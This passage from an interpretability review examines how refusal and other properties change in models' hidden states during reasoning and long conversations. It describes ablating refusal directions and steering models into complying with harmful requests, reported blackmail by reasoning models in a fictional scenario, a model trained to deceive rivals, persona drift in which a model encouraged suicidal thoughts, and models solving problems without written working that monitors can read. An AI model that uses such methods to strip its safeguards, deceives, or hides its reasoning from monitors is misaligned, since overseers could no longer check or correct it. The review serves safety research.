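They then looked for where in a trace the outcome was decided, using 32 prompts per model, chosen from those where the outcome varied widely between traces but hardly at all within one. They cut each trace after every sentence and had the model write the rest ten times. In the DeepSeek Llama model, the variation in outcome among these continuations dropped sharply over the first few sentences, and in many cases after the first. In GPT-OSS-20B, it shrank gradually over the whole trace.

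The contrast may not be due to distillation, since the two models also differ in size and the prompts differ too. The examples Yamaguchi and colleagues print for the DeepSeek model are mostly plain requests for help with wrongdoing, while those for GPT-OSS-20B are borderline questions, which may take longer to settle.

### The effect of the opening sentence

To test the effect of the opening sentence alone, Yamaguchi and colleagues made the DeepSeek Llama model start with a given sentence and sampled 15 continuations. For one request about a financial crime, the average score was 0.98 when the model opened by wondering how someone might commit the crime. It was 0.00 when the model opened by noting that someone was asking how to commit it, although the two sentences shared most of their words.

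The model usually complied when the opening treated the task as its own and refused when the opening described a request from someone else. There were exceptions, and some openings gave mixed outcomes. The same openings had similar effects in the DeepSeek Qwen model, with scores of 1.00 and 0.13 for the two above. Both models learned from DeepSeek-R1 and may have inherited the pattern, but the researchers did not test this directly.

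It probably helped that the sentences came from the model's own traces for the same request. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tried to discourage reasoning models from blackmail in a fictional scenario by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other contexts had little effect. When the researchers resampled until the model produced a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases the blackmail stopped entirely. An inserted sentence's failure to change a refusal is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning doesn't matter.

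Deleting a sentence can also mislead, because the model may write the same thing again later. Macar and colleagues therefore counted how many times they had to resample before a sentence's content stopped reappearing. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had more influence. In a study of refusal, an experimenter who deletes a remark that a request is illegal should check that the model doesn't repeat it later.

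Sometimes no single sentence in a model's reasoning is decisive. Macar and colleagues gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and selected reasoning traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then added the opening sentences of each trace to a copy of the question without the hint. The more sentences they added, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual because each sentence carried a little of the bias.

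### How much the prompt already settles

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, argue that reasoning rarely changes a model's decision to refuse or answer. They studied four models, including Qwen 3 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. When prompts that a model went on to refuse were paired with prompts that it answered, a linear probe on the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning ranked the refused prompt higher in 84 to 95 per cent of pairs. The token itself predicted refusal far less well.

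They also cut eight traces per prompt at various points and sampled eight replies from each cut. If a fraction $q$ of the replies are refusals, the remaining uncertainty is

$$4q(1-q)$$

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the replies agree. The average was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the reasoning. Switching the reasoning off altogether left the majority outcome unchanged for 70 to 97 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful.

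These results are compatible with those of Yamaguchi and colleagues, who located the decision only in prompts with unusually varied outcomes. Across all their prompts, the spread for GPT-OSS-20B was just 0.045, so its outcome seldom varied. So for most prompts, a score at the start of the reasoning predicts the outcome well. It cannot explain the remaining cases, because two traces with the same prompt and first token have the same hidden state at that token, even if one ends in refusal and the other in compliance.

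A model's written reasoning is a poor guide to when its decision changes. Ri and colleagues had other language models label each sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15 and 34 per cent of traces switched between refusal and compliance at least once, but 71 to 92 per cent of the switches had no significant effect on the reply. About three-quarters of these switches came when at least 95 per cent of replies already had the same outcome. The few switches that did have a significant effect nearly always moved the outcome in the direction of the text.

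In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) found that a linear probe on hidden states from the reasoning predicted unsafe replies better than people, large language models or text classifiers that read the reasoning. The probe did so before the reasoning was complete.

### Removing a refusal direction from reasoning models

Yamaguchi and colleagues also repeated Arditi and colleagues' directional ablation in their own four models. They extracted one direction from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the average over all reasoning tokens, then removed each at every layer and token. The table gives the mean scores for 24 held-out prompts that all four models normally refuse.

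| Model | Direction from end of prompt | Direction from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Ablation worked only partly on these prompts, which were a difficult selection. Across all 487 held-out prompts, ablation cut the refusal rate from 30–93 per cent to 0.4–10 per cent, so one fixed direction still had a great deal of control over refusal.

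Removing the direction impaired these models more than it did models without written reasoning. Scores on difficult tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning typically fell by 5 to 30 per cent of their original value, whereas Arditi and colleagues had found little change, though on different tests. In GPT-OSS-20B, removing the direction from the end of the prompt also left 40 per cent of traces unfinished, some stuck in loops or reduced to gibberish.

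The two directions generally had low cosine similarity, which Yamaguchi and colleagues take as a sign that several directions contribute to refusal. But the two came from different tokens and different selections of examples, so their low similarity alone can't show that a refusal signal changes direction while the model reasons.

### Steering with the reasoning kept, removed or rewritten

When an experimenter steers a model at every token, its reply may change because the hidden states behind the reply have changed or because the model has written different reasoning. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in the DeepSeek Llama model. They used 100 harmful instructions that the model normally refuses, and always took the most probable next token so that the output would not vary randomly. They steered by pushing hidden states at one layer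 away from refusal, using a difference-in-means vector from the end of the prompt. The table shows how many instructions the model complied with.

| Reasoning text | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 39 |
| None | Not tested | 70 |
| Rewritten under steering | 48 | 94 |

With the original reasoning held fixed, steering changed the reply in only 39 cases, and steering with a vector from the end of the reasoning changed it in 43. When the model could rewrite its reasoning under steering, compliance rose to 94 cases. Yang and colleagues then switched the steering off and gave the model only the rewritten text. It still complied with 48 of the instructions, so the text alone preserved about half the effect, even though the model had recomputed all its hidden states without steering.

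The contributions of text and steering are close to additive, since 39 and 48 make 87, which is near 94. A fixed direction can therefore have a strong effect on refusal even when much of that effect comes through the text. A full account needs the hidden states during the reply as well as the text, because the text stayed the same in 39 cases.

Yang and colleagues interpret the rise from 39 to 70 as evidence that the original reasoning actively restores refusal. That is plausible, but they did not measure how often the model complies when it has neither reasoning nor steering, so some of the 70 may come from skipping the reasoning. The original reasoning also does not always argue for refusal. In one printed example where steering succeeded with the original reasoning, the model had worked through the harmful task at length before refusing, and steering only had to change the last step.

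These results come from 100 instructions and a single model with 8 billion parameters. The steered figures are for the best layer in each set-up, so they are somewhat optimistic. The classifier Yang and colleagues chose for judging replies agreed with human labels on 86 per cent of a sample of 50.

### The refusal cliff

Another way to follow refusal is to score every token with a probe. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to distinguish harmful requests that the model refused from harmless ones that it answered. The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state at the final token before the reply, which is part of the fixed template that closes the reasoning. They then applied the probe at every token of the prompt and the reasoning, and called its output the refusal score.

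In models that often comply with harmful requests, the score for such requests rose, stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply over the closing template tokens. Yin and colleagues call this drop a refusal cliff. Models with better safety records showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and forced an answer, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often. This result makes it less likely that skipping the reasoning, by itself, explains the 70 per cent compliance in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

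Since the closing tokens are always the same, Yin and colleagues suspected that attention was bringing in something from earlier text. Attention in each layer consists of many heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs to the residual stream. For head $h$ in layer $i$, they took the update $\Delta h_{i,h}$ that the head alone would make at the cliff and gave it to the probe:

$$s_{i,h} = W^{\top} \Delta h_{i,h} + b$$

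Here $W$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and constant. Most heads contributed little, but a small number pushed the score strongly down. Removing the 3 per cent of heads that lowered the score most reduced the rate of harmful replies to below 10 per cent. The two DeepSeek distilled models normally gave harmful replies to between 19 and 38 per cent of the test prompts. The reduction is the best evidence for the proposed mechanism because it is a change in what the models wrote, not just in what the probe measured. The experiment did not measure whether the models also refused more harmless requests.

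The probe's score measures position along one fixed direction, so the curve shows how that score changes but is not a dynamical model. Because the researchers trained the probe at the final token, the low scores after the cliff are more trustworthy than the high ones before it. Tokens in the middle of the reasoning differ in kind from the final token, and a probe that is accurate at the end may respond to something other than refusal there.

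The probe may be detecting harmfulness, because all the refused examples in its training data were harmful and all the answered ones were harmless. The high scores would then mean that the model recognises a harmful request, without showing that it intends to refuse. Yin and colleagues mention both recognition and intention. To separate them, an experimenter could train a new probe at each stage of the reasoning, using only harmful requests, some refused and some answered.

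Ri and colleagues did something close to refitting at each stage, and their curve has the opposite shape. They measured the distance between the average hidden states of traces that end in refusal and those that end in compliance, relative to the spread within each group. This separation was large at the start, small in the middle and large again at the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues, who fitted a new probe at every position, found a similar dip early in the reasoning for tool calls.

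The plateau and the dip can both be real, because harmful requests may all score high on harm in the middle of the reasoning, whether or not the model will refuse them. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) also reports that scores for refusal and compliance overlap when averaged over the reasoning tokens of Qwen 3 4B. But the dip may only reflect the model writing quite different words halfway through different traces, which increases the spread of scores even if the signal stays the same.

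The cliff may be useful in practice, whatever the score represents. Yin and colleagues selected the 700 training examples with the largest drops in the score, out of about 40,000, and trained the two DeepSeek models on them. On one test set, harmful replies fell from 32 to 5 per cent for one model and from 31 to 3 per cent for the other, close to the 2.5 and 1 per cent achieved by training on the full set. However, they did not test 700 examples chosen at random, which might have worked nearly as well.

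### What a description has to include

A dynamical model of refusal in a reasoning model needs a place for the text. With sentences as steps, its general form would be

$$w_t \sim p(w \mid x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, w_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the state before sentence $t$, and $w_t$ is the sentence that the model samples from the distribution $p$. The state has to summarise the prompt and all the earlier text, not just the newest token. Without $w_t$, the fitted rule would credit the hidden state with changes that came through the words.

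The rule should also predict how often each outcome occurs, since each trace is only one sample. For most prompts, a score at the first token of the reasoning is already a good predictor and is much simpler than a dynamical model. A dynamical model has to do better on the other prompts, by predicting from the early sentences which traces will end in refusal. It should also predict what happens when an experimenter changes only the text or only the steering, as Yang and colleagues did.

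Gradual and sudden changes may need different rules. The outcomes in GPT-OSS-20B could fit a score that changes slightly with each sentence. A decisive opening sentence looks more like a switch between regimes, which researchers have also proposed for mathematical reasoning. We cannot settle this from resampled outcomes alone, because they measure how likely a refusal is from each point but don't identify the hidden states that produce it.

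### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

Steps of one sentence can be too coarse. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* found single tokens that made GPT-3.5 suddenly become confident in a final answer. If such a token occurs mid-sentence, a sentence-by-sentence analysis will attribute the change to the whole sentence.

A more serious difficulty is that a model can work something out in its layers without writing any of it down. Resampling then shows an outcome fixed from the first sentence, or one that changes abruptly between two sentences with nothing in the text to explain it. The experimenter can tell that the model has decided but not how, and has to examine hidden states from layer to layer within a single forward pass.

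This gap is growing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models it had tested earlier was about six minutes. Deciding whether to refuse a request usually takes far less work than solving such a problem, so a model like this could complete the whole decision before it writes anything.

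## Tracking representations over a conversation

A direction found in short prompts may give quite different scores by the end of a long conversation. To interpret the difference, the experimenter has to work out whether the model's state moved along the direction, the direction itself changed, or the model now represents the same content at a different point along it.

### Telling the three changes apart

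In an invented example, a model's hidden states each consist of two numbers. Before the conversation, every true answer has the hidden state (2, 0) and every false answer has (−2, 0), so a probe that scores answers by the first number separates them. The experimenter tests general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, and questions about the topic of the conversation. The margin, which is the true answer's score minus the false answer's, starts at 4 for both kinds of question.

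Now suppose that the conversation has one of these effects:

- **The state moves.** Every hidden state shifts by −1 along the direction, so true answers score 1 and false ones score −3.
- **The direction changes.** True answers are now at (0, 2) and false ones at (0, −2).
- **The content moves.** General questions stay as they were, but on the topic of the conversation true answers are now at (−2, 0) and false ones at (2, 0).

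The table gives the margins after the conversation, for the original probe and for a new probe fitted to general questions at that point.

| What happened | Original probe, general | Original probe, topic | New probe, general | New probe, topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state moved | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The direction changed | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| The content moved | 4 | −4 | 4 | −4 |

A shift that affects all answers equally doesn't change the margins, so the experimenter also needs the separate scores. General questions are just as important, because someone who tested only the topic would see a margin of −4 and might conclude that the direction had reversed. The new probe, if fitted only to topic questions, would point along (−1, 0) and seem to confirm the reversal.

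### Conversations that invert factual scores

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, ran tests of this kind, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They used yes/no questions for which "yes" and "no" were correct equally often, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting the word "yes". They gave the model each question with each answer already filled in and recorded the hidden state at the "Yes" or "No" token. This let them measure how the model represents an answer that it would not give itself. They trained a linear probe on general questions to tell factual answers from non-factual ones, then summed the margins over a set of questions $Q$:

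$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q_i \in Q} \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^{-}$ is the non-factual one. A negative total means non-factual answers score higher overall, although a few large reversals could outweigh many questions where the scores have not changed.

A three-turn prompt was enough to make the margin negative. The user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer, and two scripted exchanges gave examples, such as the claim that the Earth is larger than the sun. The announcement weakened the separation between factual and non-factual answers to new questions, and the examples reversed it. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way, and both results also appeared in Qwen 3 14B. The probe may have learned which answer the context calls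 for, since in ordinary chats that is also the factual answer.

To control for this, Lampinen and colleagues retrained the probe on general questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, and labelled them by the real facts in both cases. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) independently supports this kind of control. It reports that a standard truth probe scored 0.628, close to chance, when models played characters who deny facts. Adding questions that the model had to answer with the opposite of the truth improved a later version of the probe.

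The retrained probe still inverted over longer conversations. Lampinen and colleagues replayed two scripts as though Gemma had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but became negative for questions about the topic. The table shows the percentage of the model's own answers that were correct.

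| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness script | After chakras script |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99 | 95 | 95 |
| The model's identity | 90 | 87 | 63 |
| Consciousness | 86 | 36 | not tested |
| Chakras | 78 | not tested | 0 |

The chakras result is the clearer of the two, because the other relies on questions whose right answers are disputed, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). The table also shows that the line between general and topic questions is not sharp. Questions such as "Are you a large language model?" count as general, but they are relevant to a conversation in which the model calls itself a god, and accuracy on them fell by 27 points.

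The role the model plays seems to matter more than the subject. When Gemma wrote its own replies to nearly the same user messages about consciousness, the scores changed much as they had with the script. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin switched back and forth with the speaker. Stories the model appeared to have written at the user's request had far less effect. A story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect, and one about a language model that becomes conscious had somewhat more.

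The change was also partly reversible. Lampinen and colleagues added one exchange to the chakras script in which the user announced an evaluation and the model criticised its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions moved back towards the factual answers but stayed below zero. The margin for general questions unexpectedly shrank, although the model still answered 95 per cent of them correctly.

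The inversion also varied with model size. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion version.

### Did the direction rotate?

The general questions are the best evidence that the direction for factuality did not turn. If it had, the original probe should have failed on questions about sound in a vacuum as well as on those about chakras. The results look much more like content moving along a fixed direction. The whole state also moved somewhat, since all answers, factual or not, scored lower after the consciousness script. A fixed direction with changing scores is therefore enough to describe these results, but "factual" is no longer a good name for that direction. "The answer that fits the model's present role" may be a better one.

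The original probe cannot show whether the model also represents the real facts about chakras somewhere else. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe can miss information of this kind. A prompt gave the model a secret value of 0 or 1 and told it to report the value truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those trials could be reading either. In a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned from rewards to deceive rivals, such a probe ranked under 1 per cent of pairs correctly when the listener was a rival. A probe trained on both kinds of trial ranked all of them correctly, so the true value was still readable where the first probe had inverted. However, the second probe had about twice as many examples, and the model could copy the value from the prompt, which is easier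 than recalling a fact.

The equivalent test for a conversation would be to train one probe on both general and topic questions across several conversations, then apply it to a new one. If the probe worked there, it would show that a fixed direction for the facts exists after all.

Jayabahu also shows that fitting a new probe for every condition can create an apparent reversal. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes fitted separately to 14 versions of the instructions ranked between 8 and 100 per cent of rival pairs correctly. A single probe fitted to a reference version ranked at least 87.5 per cent correctly on all 14. In the most extreme case, the refitted probe ranked 8 per cent correctly and the reference probe 98.6 per cent on the same trials, although both ranked all ally pairs correctly. Reporting results from both probes is therefore safer.

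Measuring angles seems a more direct way to check for rotation. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) computed a truth vector for each statement by subtracting the hidden state for a false completion from the one for a true completion. They then measured the angle between the vectors computed with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. In four models, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closest in the middle layers, but they never aligned completely. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it.

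The angle for a single statement does not show whether the direction or the content changed. In the invented model, the topic's truth vector turns by 180 degrees when its content changes, even though the probe's direction stays the same. A vector from one statement also includes whatever else differs between its two completions. Either kind of change could therefore explain the larger angles for contradictory passages.

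A frozen probe may also measure something other than what its training labels suggest. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a question was correct, then applied it unchanged to later turns. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the score rose for 79 of 80 questions when the model repeated a wrong answer. It also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it. So the score went with the answer the model kept, whether or not it was true. The pattern did not hold on new questions in four other models, so it may be limited to a few models.

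Tran's experiments also show that whether a model corrects a wrong answer depends heavily on what the user writes. Repeating the question a second time fixed two of the 81 answers that were still wrong after the first repeat. Stating the correct answer fixed 75 to 95 per cent, depending on the wording.

### Steering that reverses

Using a fixed direction to control a model is a harder test of the direction than using it to describe the model. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction, at the token just before the answer, to predict whether the correct answer is "yes". Before any conversation, pushing the hidden state along this direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras, but after the chakras script, the same push made "no" more likely. For questions about consciousness, the push had a similar effect before and after the conversation.

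A change in the score cannot explain why steering has the opposite effect in a different context. The steering vector stayed the same, so for a small push, the weights that later layers give to the hidden state's entries must have changed with the context. We cannot conclude from this whether the factual scores influence the model's answers, because those scores were measured at a different token and along a different direction. Anyone who plans to steer a model in long conversations should test the vector in them.

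### A formula for context and steering

In a simpler setting, context and steering combine in a regular way. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) filled a prompt with up to 128 question-and-answer exchanges in which the assistant answered like a character such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They then asked a new question while steering the model towards or away from that character, and measured the probability of the answer that fits the character.

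Their formula comes from Bayes' rule. The odds of the character are its probability divided by the probability that it does not apply. The logarithm of the odds after seeing the evidence is the logarithm of the initial odds plus a term for the evidence. If every example counted equally, that term would grow in proportion to the number of examples $N$, but earlier work had found diminishing returns, so they used a power of $N$. Steering by $m$ times a vector $d$ raises the score along $d$ by $m\lVert d\rVert^2$. If the log odds depend linearly on that score, steering adds a constant multiple of $m$. Together this gives

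$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ represents the initial odds and the experimenters fit $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to the data. The character becomes more likely than not when the log odds pass zero, which happens at

$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With $a = 2$, $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the unsteered model needs 36 examples to reach even odds. Steering one unit towards the character lowers this number to 16, and steering one unit away raises it to 64. Near the threshold, a small change in steering or in the number of examples can therefore greatly change the answers.

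For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's average probabilities. Bigelow and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The formula failed under very strong steering, and steering had no clear effect in one other small model.

Here a fixed direction is enough to control behaviour, and a short rule describes how its effect combines with context. However, the rule predicts answers from the number of examples, not each hidden state from the previous one. The examples also all support the same character, whereas parts of a real conversation can support different ones.

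The formula conflicts with the steering result for chakras. Since $a$ is constant, a given push always moves the log odds in the same direction, regardless of context length. A reversal would require $a$ to depend on the content of the conversation. The two studies used different vectors and very different contexts, so both results can be right, but the formula needs to be checked before it is applied to open-ended conversations.

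### Drift along a persona direction

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, provide the best case for a fixed direction along which a model's score changes. They had three models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, answer questions both normally and while playing 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts. Their persona direction is the difference-in-means vector from the role-played answers to the normal ones. Steering away from the normal end made the models more likely to give themselves a human name or an invented past.

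To study drift, they had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four topics. The score stayed in the normal range during help with coding and writing, but fell well below it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B's score moved steadily away from the normal end, and the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

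Drift over a conversation may come mostly from the user's messages rather than from the model's earlier state. Lu and colleagues predicted the score of each reply from the user message just before it. The message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in the score, but only 10 per cent of the variance in its change since the previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and less on where the model was before.

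These figures don't establish that conclusion. Suppose coding conversations always score about 8 and conversations about emotional problems always score about 2, with small random changes between turns. The topic would be clear from each message, so the message would predict the score very well but the change between turns hardly at all, whether or not the previous state had any influence. A better test is whether adding the previous score to the message improves the prediction. Another is to send a message from late in a conversation as the first message of a new one and compare the scores.

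In a further experiment, Lu and colleagues found that history does affect behaviour. They had Qwen 3 32B play a role in the first turn and then asked a harmful question unrelated to it, using the same 440 questions after each of 2,750 openings. The further the first reply was from the normal end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. This differs from the factuality results, where unrelated questions were largely unaffected. It is consistent with a shift in the whole state, which changes how the model handles any request. Distance from the normal end does not fully predict harmful replies, however. Angels and demons were about equally far from it, but the model gave more harmful replies after playing a demon.

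Limiting the score also changed behaviour. If $v$ is the persona direction, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest score allowed, the intervention is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the score of the hidden state $h$. With $\tau = 4$, a score of 2.5 rises to 4 and a score of 6 stays the same. Applied at several layers in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, this reduced harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering performance on four other tests. For monitoring and limiting persona drift, then, a fixed direction works well, and nobody has yet shown that a dynamical model would do better.

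### Emotions in a story

Each sentence in a story can change the model's state, as it can in a conversation. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B short stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate the story so far for six emotions. Separately, they recorded the hidden state at the end of each sentence without asking about emotions. In one story, a boy falls down a hole, finds some trapped creatures and frees them. The happiness rating dropped when he fell, the sadness rating rose when he found the creatures, and both reversed when he freed them.

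Linear probes at layer 9 predicted these ratings from the hidden states with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probes stayed the same for every sentence and story, so six fixed directions with changing scores are enough to follow the emotions.

The researchers also used UMAP to map the hidden states in two dimensions, where each story traces a path across a manifold of emotions. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, calls these "meandering paths" in a less technical account, *Meandering on Manifolds*. On a similar map of the ratings, distances between emotions had a correlation of 0.93 with distances in human judgements of how pleasant and intense each emotion is.

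The map shows the distances between emotions, which the separate scores do not show directly. These distances helped to predict the side effects of steering (a correlation of 0.65), such as higher ratings for anger after steering towards sadness. This is a reason to describe emotions together, as with the curved routes between weekdays in manifold steering, but not yet a reason to use a dynamical model. The story supplies each new sentence, and the researchers did not fit a rule that predicts where the path goes next. The hidden states also encode how far the story has progressed, so part of the movement may be unrelated to emotion.

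Steering in this study also depended on how the researchers obtained the direction. Adding a probe's vector at one layer had an effect that disappeared within a few layers, but adding it across a range of layers made the effect last. A difference-in-means vector worked at a single layer, so accurate probes again did not give the best steering vectors.

### What earlier text predicts

The studies above choose a property and then follow it. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) instead split the whole hidden state into a part that earlier text accounts for and a remainder. They did this because sparse autoencoders treat each token separately, which amounts to assuming that features at one token are independent of those at the next. They found that this assumption does not hold for real hidden states. The number of dimensions needed to describe the states grew as the text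 went on, and the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variance in a token's hidden state.

Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, writes the hidden state at token $t$ as

$$x_t = x_{p,t} + x_{n,t} = D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}$$

where $D$ is a dictionary of directions and the two $z$ vectors say how much of each direction to use. An attention step computes the predictable part, $x_{p,t}$, from the hidden states of earlier tokens. The novel part, $x_{n,t}$, uses a few directions to cover what is left.

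In Gemma 2 2B, the predictable part tended to stay similar within each event of a story and change when the next event began. In chat transcripts, it separated the user's text from the assistant's and followed a smooth path. It scored about 2 on a measure of how much a path twists, compared with 25 to 30 for the novel part and for ordinary sparse autoencoders.

Some of this smoothness comes from the method, because a weighted average of earlier tokens changes slowly whatever the text. For stories, the predictable part contributed about three-quarters of the size of the reconstructed hidden states but alone explained only 11 per cent of their variance, compared with 64 per cent for the novel part, so much of what it captures may be common to most tokens. The chat results are also weak evidence about long conversations, since they cover only the first 350 tokens and mostly a single turn.

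The dictionary $D$ is the same at every token, so this method also describes change as scores moving along fixed directions, but it uses many directions at once. It adds an estimate of how much the earlier text contributes to those scores. This estimate does not forecast the hidden state from the earlier text alone, because the attention step uses the current hidden state to select which earlier tokens to draw on.

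## Fitting a dynamical model to recorded activity

The methods so far describe where a hidden state is or how a score has changed. A dynamical model predicts the next state, so an experimenter can test it on recordings not used to fit it.

### From recordings to a rule

The experimenter first chooses a time axis and the hidden state to record at each step, such as the one at the last token of every sentence. The experimenter then fits the rule to some of the recorded trajectories and tests it on the rest. Each trajectory has to go entirely into one set. Sentences from the same chain of reasoning share a topic and vocabulary, so fitting the rule to half of them and testing it on the other half would overstate how well it predicts new trajectories.

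The next step is to reduce the number of values in each hidden state. A linear rule for 4,000 values has 16 million coefficients, far too many to estimate from a few tens of thousands of steps, while a rule for 40 values has only 1,600. Principal component analysis is usually used for this, but it may discard the direction that matters for the behaviour. Someone studying refusal can avoid this by keeping the score along the refusal direction as a coordinate.

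The simplest rule to fit is linear:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + b + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the shortened state, $u_t$ is the input and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error. The matrix $A$ specifies how each coordinate of the state affects the next state, $B$ specifies how the input does, and $b$ is a constant. Least squares finds the $A$, $B$ and $b$ that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

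The usual measure of success on the test set is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_{t+1} - \hat x_{t+1} \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_{t+1} - \bar x \rVert^2}$$

where $\hat x_{t+1}$ is the prediction and $\bar x$ is the average state. A perfect rule scores 1, a rule no better than always predicting the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

A high $R^2$ can be weak evidence for a fitted model. Suppose that at each step a score keeps 95 per cent of its distance from its average, and random noise is added. The correct rule predicts the next step with an $R^2$ of 0.9025, but predicting no change gives 0.90. An experimenter should therefore report the results for "no change" and for a single linear rule before claiming that a more complicated model is necessary. Forecasting several steps ahead, by feeding each prediction back into the rule, is a harder test.

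### What a rule adds to a score

Take a score $s$ along some direction, and suppose the fitted rule is

$$s_{t+1} = 0.8\,s_t + 0.2$$

The score settles at 1, because $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 = 1$. If an experimenter then pushes it down by 0.5, it goes from 0.5 to 0.6, then 0.68, then 0.744, so the gap shrinks from −0.5 to −0.256 in three steps. With a direction alone, the experimenter could measure the score at each step but could not predict its values after the push.

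The coefficient determines whether the effect of a single push fades, persists or grows. After a push of −0.5, a coefficient of 1 would keep the gap at −0.5, and a coefficient of 1.2 would widen it to −0.864 in three steps. With a coefficient of 0.8, a single push fades, but a push of −0.5 at every step builds up, and the gap approaches −2.5. The rule therefore predicts different effects for steering once and steering at every token.

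These predictions can fail even if the rule fits undisturbed recordings perfectly. In a language model, the score might follow the rule only because the text changes gradually. A push that leaves the next word unchanged has no effect on the same layer at the next token, so the gap could close in one step instead of shrinking by a fifth. Testing the predictions requires making the push and comparing the recovery with the forecast.

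### Rotations in motor cortex

Churchland and colleagues, whose 2012 study of reaching set the dynamical view against the tuning view, used a more restricted linear rule. They averaged each neuron's activity over repeats of the same reach, subtracted the average over all reaches, and reduced the result to six dimensions with principal component analysis. Their method, jPCA, then fits

$$\dot x = M x, \qquad M^{\top} = -M$$

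The condition on $M$ permits only rotation. In two dimensions, the matrix has to be

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\omega \\ \omega & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

so a state at (1, 0) moves towards (0, 1) at a speed set by $\omega$, and its distance from the centre never changes. A push does not fade as it did in the scalar example. It moves the state to a larger or smaller circle, or puts it ahead of or behind where it would have been.

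They found the shared rotations in about 200 milliseconds of activity around the start of the movement. Neither simulated neurons tuned to hand velocity nor muscle recordings showed consistent rotations. Researchers still dispute the rotations. jPCA always returns the best rotation it can find, so its fit needs to be compared with that of an unrestricted matrix.

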